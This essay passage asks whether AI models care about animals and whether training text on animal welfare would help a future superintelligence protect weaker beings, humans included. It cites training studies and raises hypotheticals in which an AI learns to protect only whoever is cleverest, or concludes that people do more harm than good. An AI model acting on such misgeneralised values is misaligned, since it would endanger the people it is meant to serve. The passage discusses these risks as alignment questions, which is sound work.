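An AI's obedience protects people as long as they give the orders. If they no longer could, they would need the AI to care about them without being told to. The travel test suggests that current models do not reliably show such care for animals.

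### Should people treat animals better because an AI might copy them?

The Roman philosopher Seneca advised slave owners to treat their inferiors as they would want their superiors to treat them. Some people now apply this to animals and AI, arguing that people who want a superintelligence to be kind to weaker beings should be kind to weaker beings themselves.

This is reasonable moral advice, but it only works as a prediction if the treatment of hens can somehow affect an AI. The most plausible way is through training text. If people treated animals better, they would presumably also write about them differently, and models seem to pick up public criticism of particular activities.

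Anyone who can teach an AI to care about suffering can presumably teach it to care about humans directly. Changing a model's training data is also much easier than changing how farms treat animals. Sentient Futures reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, went from the worst score on its benchmark to the best after training on about 3,000 specially written documents. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) found that even the wording of training text could shift a small model's stance on animals.

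The best answer to this reply is that developers may not teach the lesson they intend. An AI trained on thousands of examples in which it protects humans could instead learn to protect whoever is cleverest, because the two rules would agree in nearly every example. The medicine dilemmas are a hint that this could happen, and nobody would notice the mistake until an AI was cleverer than the people it was supposed to protect. Examples in which the AI protects a pig or a fish would help to distinguish the two rules, because the weaker party is neither human nor clever. An AI that cared about anything able to suffer would have a reason to protect people however much cleverer than them it became.

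This is a good argument for including animals in an AI's training, but a much weaker one for reforming farms, since developers can write the training examples themselves. An AI that cared equally about every animal might also decide that people do more harm than good, so developers would still have to teach it to respect people's lives and choices.

Later training could weaken either lesson. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), researchers trained a model to be compassionate towards animals and then gave it ordinary helpfulness training, which lowered its score on a broader test of moral reasoning by 25.5 percentage points.

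Specially written documents do not address one version of the argument. A superintelligence could learn what people do as well as what they tell it, and might conclude that even people who disapprove of cruelty accept it when kindness is inconvenient. No one knows whether it would then copy them. Treating animals better would give it less evidence for that conclusion, but companies are training their models now, and the planned EU cage ban might not fully apply until 2040.
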